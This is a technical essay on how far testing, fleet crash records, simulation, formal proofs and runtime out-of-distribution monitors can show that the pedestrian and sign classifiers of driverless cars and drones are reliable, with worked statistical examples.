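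$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, $n$ is 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters. For 1 in a million it is about 3 million.

A test has 95% confidence if a classifier that exceeds the allowed error rate would fail it at least 95% of the time. A classifier that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of being within that rate, because if a developer submits only classifiers that exceed it, every one that passes exceeds it too.

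The testers can also allow a few failures, provided they fix the number in advance, but the test gets longer:

| Failures allowed | Encounters for 1 in 10,000 | Encounters for 1 in a million | Miles for 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4.7 million | 435 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million | 578 million |

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars. If each car met 50 people a day in or near its path, the classifiers would miss 20 people a day at that rate. Lidar or a cautious planner would probably protect most of them, but the classifier's own test doesn't measure that protection.

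### 275 million miles

The last column of the table applies the same calculation to whole vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher than that. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also gives this figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

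Even this would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would require data on about 96 deaths, because the relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to its square root ($1.96/\sqrt{96} = 0.2$). At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

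By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so they could not have supported the decision to open it. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the necessary distance at a billion miles.

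### Limits for very reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common target for software whose failure could destroy an airliner is one failure in a billion hours. Showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing under the zero-failure bound, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Testing to the limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour in the lane-keeping example would take 34,000 years of driving.

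Two papers from 1993 explain why this problem is hard to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, also need an impractical amount of testing. They then considered redundancy. If a camera classifier and a lidar classifier each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Two tests of practical length could check the individual rates, but they would establish the joint rate only if the failures were independent, and fog can blind both sensors. To show by experiment that joint failures are as rare as independence predicts, testers would need about 300 million encounters, as many as they would need to test the combined system directly.

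Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record says about the future. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and the system then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a drone that has flown 1,000 hours without a failure has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of flying another 1,000 without one.

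Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Such levels can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing can verify a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 but not a limit of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, so a developer who needs the latter has to combine testing with other evidence.

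### What the calculation assumes

The bound holds only if the test encounters resemble those in operation, the trials are independent, the labels are correct and the classifier doesn't change after testing. All four assumptions are doubtful for a classifier on the road.

The mix of pedestrians, weather and light that a car meets changes with the season and the city. Suppose the classifier misses 1 person in 100 on wet nights and nobody otherwise. If 1% of its encounters with people happen on wet nights, it misses 1 person in 10,000 overall. If the operator expands to a rainier city where that share is 5%, the same classifier misses 1 person in 2,000 there, which is five times the earlier rate.

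Developers can respond by measuring an operational profile, a table of how often each condition occurs in service, and drawing test encounters in those proportions. But 30,000 encounters drawn this way would include only about 300 on wet nights, and 300 encounters without a miss can only show that the miss rate there is below about 1 in 100. Stratified sampling instead fixes the number of tests in each condition. With 10,000 failure-free encounters each for day, dry night and wet night, testers can claim with 95% confidence that all three miss rates are below about 1 in 2,400. The overall bound is about four times weaker than with proportional sampling, but the bound for wet nights is about 24 times stronger, and an operator can recalculate the overall bound when the mix of conditions changes. Stratification doesn't help with conditions that nobody listed.

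Frames depend on one another, which is why the test counts encounters, but encounters can also be dependent. Pedestrian encounters on the same drive share the weather, the streets and any dirt on the lens. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. If the 30,000 encounters come from 300 drives of 100 each and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9 and the test is equivalent to about 2,750 independent encounters. It then supports a miss rate of roughly 1 in 900. Spreading the same number of encounters over more drives, cars and months would recover much of the lost sample size.

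Tests can also miss errors that the classifier shares with the labels. If a classifier reports a person and the label marks the road as empty, an engineer will look at the image and correct whichever is wrong. But if the labeller and the classifier both overlook a man in a dark coat, the test records a success and nobody looks again. Developers can use lidar or a second camera to audit a random sample of the images on which the classifier and label agree, or stage encounters in which they know where everyone is. The audit has to be large because the zero-failure bound applies to it as well. Checking 3,000 of these images without finding an overlooked person shows only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one, which is too weak to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

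As for change, Strigini points out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that RAND's calculation takes for granted that the system and its use stay the same. Developers retrain classifiers all the time. Amazon's two drones that shut down in mid-air did so after a software update. The usual safeguard is regression testing, which means running the new version on the old tests. It is most informative when engineers run both versions on the same recordings and examine every encounter where they differ. If the old version misses people at a rate $p_{\text{old}}$, and the new version misses someone the old one found at a rate $d$, then

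$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d.$$

Engineers can run the old and new versions of a classifier on millions of recorded encounters, because they need no labels for those where both versions agree. But recordings can't show how the new version behaves in closed loop.

Repeated testing can also make a pass weaker evidence of reliability. A classifier whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes a zero-failure test 5% of the time. If a team tests up to twenty such versions, each on a fresh set of encounters, and ships the first that passes, it has a 64% chance of shipping one. Reusing the same images is worse, because developers learn from each failure which images the next version must get right.

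### Adding other evidence

In the same message, Strigini agrees with RAND's conclusion only for someone whose sole evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Bayesian inference lets an assessor base an initial estimate of safety on other evidence, such as a careful design or results from an earlier model, and update that estimate with the test results. This is dangerous if the initial estimate is too optimistic, because an assessor who begins almost certain that the classifier is safe will still be almost certain after very little testing.

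Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor doesn't have to state a complete set of prior beliefs, only a partial one, such as a probability $\theta$ that the miss rate is at most some low value $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. To claim a rate of at most $b$, where $b$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the worst case puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and all the rest just above $b$. After $n$ encounters without a miss, confidence in the claim is at least

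$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

If $b$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who is initially 90% sure that the classifier achieves the lower rate needs about 8,300 failure-free encounters to reach 95% confidence, instead of 30,000. An assessor who is initially 50% sure needs about 33,000, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

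The assessor would need another kind of evidence to justify the 90%, for example about which image features the classifier relies on. Engineers can't cite a complete specification for a neural network, and they can't count good results on earlier tests twice.

### What fleet records show

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most recent independent study of driverless mileage. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, trivial contacts and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159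 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Only Waymo published its mileage in usable form, and its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles. The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, and it covers over 222 billion miles of driving, excluding freeways. The expected numbers below are the human crash rates multiplied by 50 million miles.

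| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a known injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Hit a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is far too large to be due to chance, but the rows for pedestrians and cyclists, which matter most for an image classifier, are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a rate well above the human rate.

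Judging which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, but their check supported their judgments. According to the reports, police were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of the others. The injury figure is less certain because seven more Waymo crashes had an unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72% instead of 81%. Nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Waymo's crashes were also more often on slow roads, with 48% on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. The researchers could not adjust for this difference because they lacked mileage by speed limit.

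Waymo's own comparison covers over five times the distance and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark, and at this mileage that improvement is hard to dismiss. Although the figures are Waymo's, they are based on public crash reports, and the method was published in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025).

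Critics cited by Infobae object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That weakens the objection about old cars but not about distracted drivers. The result can also depend heavily on the comparison group. Miller (2026) quotes, and rejects, a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes corresponds to about three events, so comparisons with an unusually safe group of drivers will be unstable for some time.

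Other companies don't release comparable mileage figures, and *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that there is no common measure for their claims. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### Why a good fleet doesn't prove a good classifier

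A crash rate depends on the whole vehicle and its surroundings, not only on the classifier. If a classifier misses 1 pedestrian in 100, the car's lidar catches 99% of those misses, and one in ten of the remaining misses ends in a collision, the car hits 1 pedestrian in 100,000. A car with only cameras would have the same collision rate if its classifier missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The classifiers' miss rates differ by a factor of 100, but an engineer could not tell them apart by counting collisions. If the engineer moved the first classifier to the camera-only car because of its collision record, that car would hit pedestrians 100 times as often.

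Waymo's record also benefits from remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, and it combines data from many software releases. Waymo says the record doesn't establish whether a release is safe enough. The company decides that before deployment, based on its safety case.

A system can have a good average safety record and still have a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software over problems with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones during a period when its injury rate was far below that of human drivers. Such situations account for too few miles to affect the average much. In an exchange on Koopman's newsletter, one participant describes a central tension between possible gains in overall safety and particular unsafe behaviour, such as endangering schoolchildren.

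Fleet logs, unlike crash counts, can provide direct evidence about a classifier. An operator could identify every person the lidar tracked at close range, check whether the camera classifier had labelled them in time, and apply the zero-failure bound to those encounters. The count would still omit people whom neither sensor detected.

### When a simulated failure rate counts

A simulator can generate 3 million pedestrian encounters in days, with correct labels and in closed loop. If the classifier misses nobody in 3 million encounters, its simulated miss rate is below 1 in a million. The regression-testing inequality shows how much of this carries over to the street. A real miss either also occurs in the simulator's version of the encounter or it doesn't, so

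$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d,$$

where $d$ is now the rate of real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce. To estimate $d$, engineers have to recreate real encounters in the simulator and run the classifier on both versions. If they do this for 3,000 encounters and find no such miss, $d$ is below 1 in 1,000. The real miss rate is then also below about 1 in 1,000, and the 3 million simulated encounters have contributed almost nothing to the bound.

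A failure rate measured in simulation counts only if the developer shows that the classifier makes the same errors in simulation as in reality, in the conditions the claim covers. Realistic-looking images are not enough. The classifier should miss objects at similar distances and for similar lengths of time. The simulated brakes and road users have to respond as real ones do, and scenarios have to occur as often as they do in reality. If engineers deliberately simulate wet nights a hundred times more often than they occur, they must divide the weight of each wet-night result by a hundred, which again requires an operational profile.

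The synthetic rain added to the stop-sign images can be checked the same way. Engineers photograph the same streets in clear weather and in real rain, add artificial rain to the clear photographs, and compare the classifier's miss rates on the two rainy sets. If real rain raises the miss rate from 2% to 6% but artificial rain raises it only to 3%, the synthetic test shows half the real miss rate. Developers should also avoid training and testing with the same rain generator, because the classifier may learn to handle only that generator's patterns.

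Waymo cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its simulated driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation like this does not test the classifier if the simulator gives the planner the true positions of all objects.

Simulation can meet a lower standard when it is used to find faults than when it is used to demonstrate reliability, because a false alarm wastes only the time taken to check it. If the classifier misses a simulated child behind a parked van, engineers can spend an afternoon staging the scene with a dummy on a test track to see whether the real system fails too.

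### The doubt that remains

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They distinguish the uncertainty calculated with a statistical method from doubt about whether the method's assumptions hold. They record doubts about the assumptions as "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might not hold, such as insufficient test coverage, and require the developer to address each one.

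The doubt about assumptions can easily be the larger. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that all four assumptions hold, in which case the miss rate is 1 in 10,000. In the other 10% of cases some assumption has failed and the rate is 1 in 100. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 1 in 900. If ten times as much testing of the same kind lowers the first rate to 1 in 100,000, the average improves only to about 1 in 990. If the assessor instead finds evidence that raises the 90% to 99%, it improves to about 1 in 5,000.

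More encounters of the same kind can't provide that evidence. The classifier that relies on crosswalk stripes, from the earlier example, could pass 30,000 encounters at crosswalks without a miss, so testers would see no failure that made them suspect it relied on the stripes.

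## Inputs that differ from the test data

A classifier that passed its test at crosswalks in dry weather will later have to detect people in fog, through a dirty lens and beside vehicles absent from its training and test images. Its performance in these conditions depends on generalisation, robustness, calibration and the recognition of out-of-distribution inputs, four properties that are easy to confuse.

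### Four separate properties

Generalisation means that the classifier does about as well on new inputs of the same kind as it did in development. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ the distribution of images $x$ and correct labels $y$ in the operating domain, and $\hat e$ the error rate that developers measured. The claim is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x) \neq y\big] \le \hat e + \varepsilon,$$

where the allowance $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of independent samples grows. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, use a bound of this form for a camera network that spots other aircraft. Their report is a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight software. On the road, a classifier generalises if it misses 1% of pedestrians in test images of Munich in summer and about 1% in fresh images of Munich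 in summer. The bound does not cover Munich in January.

Robustness means that the label stays the same when the image changes in a way that should not matter:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The set $S(x)$ might contain an image of the same street with raindrops on the lens. A classifier can generalise well and still miss a pedestrian behind a raindrop if the operating domain has almost no rain. A classifier that labels everything "background" is useless but perfectly robust, because its label never changes.

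Calibration concerns the confidence score $p_k$ for a label $k$. The score is calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = k \mid p_k = c) = c,$$

so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" contain one. A drone needs this if it rejects any landing patch with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a person. But if 10% of all boxes contain people, a classifier that gives every box a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and cannot find anyone.

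Developers often correct overconfident scores by dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax. With a constant of 2, the "pedestrian" score for the woman at dusk in the first example drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The division doesn't change the order of the labels, so it can't correct a wrong label. Developers choose the constant using a particular set of images, and a constant that suits clear weather may leave the scores too high in fog.

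Recognition of out-of-distribution inputs needs a score $s(x)$ for how unfamiliar an image is, and an alarm threshold $\tau$. With $D'$ as the distribution of unfamiliar images, the requirement is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[s(x) > \tau\big] \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[s(x) > \tau\big] \ge 1 - \beta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest permitted false-alarm rate and $1-\beta$ is the lowest permitted detection rate. If a drone's classifier was trained on images of grass, roofs and water, the drone should raise an alarm when it first flies over snow. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary flights, but they cannot sample every kind of unfamiliar image, so a detection rate measured on snow may not hold for smoke.

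A classifier can label unfamiliar images correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. TaxiNet often got the heading wrong in the dark, although its image collection contained many dark images. A detector built from that collection to flag unfamiliar images would have had no basis for flagging an image because it was dark.

### Fog, rain, glare and failed sensors

Weather affects cameras and lidar differently, and combining them does not always help. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) applied simulated weather to recorded drives and scored several object detectors by mean average precision, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The weather rows below give results at the highest of five severity levels.

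| Condition | Camera only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion-MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Strong sunlight | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| All cameras lost | 0.0 | Unaffected | 56.2 |
| Lidar lost | Unaffected | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the combined detector still receives every camera image but finds nothing, while a camera-only detector scores 34.3. The combined detector came to depend on the lidar during training, and its later layers cannot use the camera features alone. A safety argument that counts the camera as a backup for the lidar would be wrong for this detector.

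Zhang and colleagues added a second camera pathway that does not use lidar, and blanked out the lidar in a quarter of the training samples and the cameras in another quarter. The score without lidar rose from zero to 32.8, with almost no extra computing time. The score in the strongest snow rose only to 2.5. A vehicle with either version should not drive in such snow, so its operating domain should include a snow limit.

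A detection score still does not show how the vehicle will behave. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used recordings to measure the effects of 72 artificial disturbances of camera and lidar data. They then fed the disturbances that ran fast enough into a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a city street at 20 km/h. The car used either a network that turns camera images into steering commands or a conventional program that groups lidar points into objects. Neither system is strictly an image classifier, but the tests show how sensor errors affect the car's controls.

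Randomly thinning out the lidar points removed an average of 26% of the lidar program's detections in the recordings, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. Simulated rain removed only 9%, yet the car failed at all three severities. In the live runs, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the program's output and reappeared, which probably kept the planner from producing a stable path. This fits the earlier finding that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the average share of detections lost.

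The camera results were just as hard to predict. In the recordings, simulated raindrops on the lens caused eight times the steering error of one image filter. Yet the car finished the route with the raindrops at full strength, while with the filter it crashed after 96% of the distance. Simulated sun glare made it steer too little in the bends about halfway along the route. The camera versions of fog and falling rain were not tested on the road because the computer took too long to generate them for each frame.

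Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the steering network on disturbed images and tested it on the road with real glare, raindrops, mud on the windscreen and wet streets. They report that it was more robust and performed no worse in normal conditions. They made three runs per condition on a single street, so the results are better evidence for the training method than for any particular failure rate.

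### Deliberately altered signs

People can also alter a traffic sign so that a classifier misreads it or fails to see it. Most research tests these attacks on academic models, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested them on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of certain systems, but the success rate across all systems was much lower than academic results had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so a later misreading does not erase the earlier detection.

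A success rate against a bare classifier, like a miss rate per frame, is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a car. Carmakers have also had two years since these tests to change the software, so the measurements may no longer apply to the cars on sale.

### What a formal proof covers

A test tries some altered images, whereas formal verification covers every image in a defined set. The property that tools usually try to prove is

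$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x).$$

In words, the label of this one image does not change as long as no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$.

A toy classifier with two-pixel images shows how a robustness proof works. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the next-best score by $m = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, and the image has $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, so the margin is 0.5. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst change lowers the first pixel by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$, which reduces the margin to $0.5 - 5\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon$ below 0.1 the margin stays positive, so the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many images within that range.

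Real networks are harder to check because many neurons set negative values to zero. A tool computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the final margin. If that range includes zero, the tool splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and recomputes the range for each. Each split can double the number of cases.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that current tools attempt:

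| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| General image classifiers in the main track | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to tiny images, within 100 seconds each |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million, nearly all limited to +1 or −1 | Five values of $\epsilon$ for three images per network |
| VGG-16, an older large classifier | 138 million | Changes ranging from a single pixel to all of them |

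An object detector was also included, but with a much smaller network than usual and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A tool may still run out of time on a network that was included. A fair estimate is that networks of a few million parameters are now practical for some images. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG-16.

Under the strict scoring rules, three of the seven tools returned 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers also found altered images that violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Developers who rely on a proof therefore need to check that it holds for the arithmetic of the vehicle's computer.

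Even a correct proof about pixel distance says little about weather. Fog mixes the light from an object with scattered light, so that a pixel of brightness $I$ becomes

$$I' = tI + (1-t)A,$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ the share of light that gets through. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, take a dark coat with brightness 40, fog with brightness 200 and $t = 0.8$. The coat becomes 72, a change of 32. At a distance of 40 metres, this corresponds to a visibility of about 540 metres, which is fairly light fog. The largest $\epsilon$ for the traffic signs was 15.

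Raising $\epsilon$ to 32 does not solve the problem. If the woman in the coat stands in front of a van with brightness 60, the set now includes an image in which coat and van both have brightness 50, so she is no longer visible. No classifier should keep the label "pedestrian" for that image. An $\epsilon$ large enough for light fog can therefore require the wrong label, because it lets every pixel change independently, while fog changes them together.

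Researchers can instead prove that a property holds across a range of values of a physical quantity. One competition task varies the position of an indoor robot's camera, sometimes by only a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses an image generator to feed a network for aircraft taxiing. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The proof covers meaningful changes, but only for images that the generator can produce.

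Physical units also matter in ordinary robustness tests, because an operator cannot compare a fog setting of "severity 5" with a weather report. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, specifies rain for lidar as a rainfall rate, but fog for cameras as a severity level from a software library. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the domain of an automated parking system in metres of visibility and centimetres of rain per hour.

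When limits are stated in units such as metres, a reader can spot a bad one. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a program to refine their limits from simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules covers a fast car in heavy rain. Read in the units they give, the rule appears to place the car inside its domain when visibility is below 2,615 metres and outside it when visibility is better.

### Two ways to detect trouble during operation

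Since neither tests nor proofs cover every condition, many designs add a runtime monitor, and EASA's objectives ask for several. One common out-of-distribution detector is the autoencoder, a pair of networks that Cima and colleagues describe. The first network compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers use it as follows:

1. They train both networks on images from the operating domain, so that the rebuilt images closely match the originals.
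2. They run the pair on ordinary images that they held back, and record the difference between each original and its copy.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that, say, 1% of these ordinary images exceed it.
4. On the vehicle, the monitor rebuilds each camera image and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the threshold.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the compressed list may have fewer than a hundred. If the lists from a new flight are distributed differently from those in development, the images must be too. But different kinds of image can produce similar lists, so a match between the lists doesn't show that the images match. A smooth snowfield may even be easier to rebuild than a familiar street, in which case the monitor raises no alarm.

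Simple brightness and contrast checks can catch some of what the autoencoder misses, if they run on the original image. Cima and colleagues point out that brightening a dark image in software gives it normal brightness but doesn't restore the lost detail.

An ensemble instead measures uncertainty by how much several versions of the classifier disagree. Engineers might train five versions from different random starting points, run all five on each image, and compute the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If the versions give a box scores of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.28. If all five give 0.6, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The disagreement in the first case suggests that the training data were not enough to determine whether the box contains a pedestrian, which is a reason for the planner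 to slow down.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses these two numbers and finds that, of the weather settings tested, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most. An ensemble needs several times the computing power of a single classifier, and its members can all make the same mistake. For example, Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and five classifiers could all classify that sky as empty with high confidence.

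Recent detection rates are modest when false alarms have to be rare. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), which monitors a vehicle's data over time rather than its images, reports these results for its best-described setting:

| False-alarm rate | Anomalies detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 23.4% |
| 5% | 52.9% |
| 52.8% | 95% |

Researchers often publish only the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) puts this rate at about 95% for a useless detector, because a detector that raises alarms at random must flag 95% of ordinary inputs to catch 95% of unusual ones. A false-alarm rate of 52.8% is real progress by comparison, but still too high for any vehicle to operate. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, instead fixes false alarms at 0.5% of episodes (whole runs of the robot). At that setting, several detectors that had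 separated normal from abnormal data reasonably well lost much of their sensitivity. Other monitors use a classifier's attention maps, a form of explanation, and their evaluations should report the same figures.

### How often would the vehicle stop?

Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop about every ten seconds. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the car stops. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would still make about 1,440 needless stops a day.

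However, false alarms are rarely independent. If low sun causes them in runs of ten frames, the same 1% false-alarm rate produces 36 runs an hour. The three-frame rule suppresses none of them, so the car stops every 100 seconds on average.

For a drone, the false-alarm rate per flight matters more. A ten-minute flight contains 6,000 frames. If frames were independent, a monitor that acts on single frames would need a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 6 million frames to needlessly abort no more than 1 flight in 1,000.

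Even a low false-alarm rate per flight can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 flights meet unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor detects 90 of them but also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other 99,900 flights. It aborts about 590 flights, about 500 of them unnecessarily. An operator who sees that about five in six aborts were unnecessary will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which also lowers the detection rate.

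### What a monitor has to prove

A monitor adds safety only if it reacts when the classifier fails dangerously, so the relevant measure is the share of dangerous failures it catches. A high detection rate on unusual images is weak evidence that the monitor catches these failures, because the classifier may handle many of those images correctly and fail on ordinary ones.

Establishing that figure takes a lot of testing. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches 99% of a classifier's misses, testers need 299 independent misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the classifier misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, they need about 3 million encounters to collect that many. Testing the classifier and monitor together as one system would take no longer than this, as with a pair of redundant classifiers. Staged and simulated misses are quicker to collect, but they have to resemble real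 ones.

The alarm also has to come in time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) evaluates a monitor by its detection delay and the mean time from the start of normal operation to a false alarm. Engineers can compare the delay with the stopping distance, and a two-second delay would be too long to protect the woman who steps out at dusk.

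Some monitors keep adapting after deployment, so they need further checks. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that store inputs they classify as unusual and learn from them. Without a safeguard, over 90% of the stored inputs could be wrong. With the paper's proposed safeguard, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% but reached 12.1% in the worst of 4,800 test configurations. If makers relied only on the average, false alarms could stop a vehicle about twice as often as they promised.

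Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor can make up for weak evidence about the network. A monitor that can recognise an unsafe runway may need to be as complex as the system it supervises, and developers might do better to put that complexity into the main system. Switching to a fallback can also introduce new hazards. Daedalean has a commercial interest in networks that are themselves highly assured, but the argument applies to any monitor that has to interpret a scene.

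It applies less to simple checks that use other information. In one taxiing system the report describes, a monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centre line, or if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but its developers do not trust it to enforce safety.

### Where the vehicle goes after an alarm

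A car with driver assistance can hand control to its driver, if the driver is watching. A driverless car can first slow down, then pull over or stop in its lane. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 14 metres to 5. Pulling over requires perception, so a car with a blinded camera needs another sensor to find a clear place. Stopping in the lane is simple, but Cima and colleagues note that standing still on a highway may not be the safest state.

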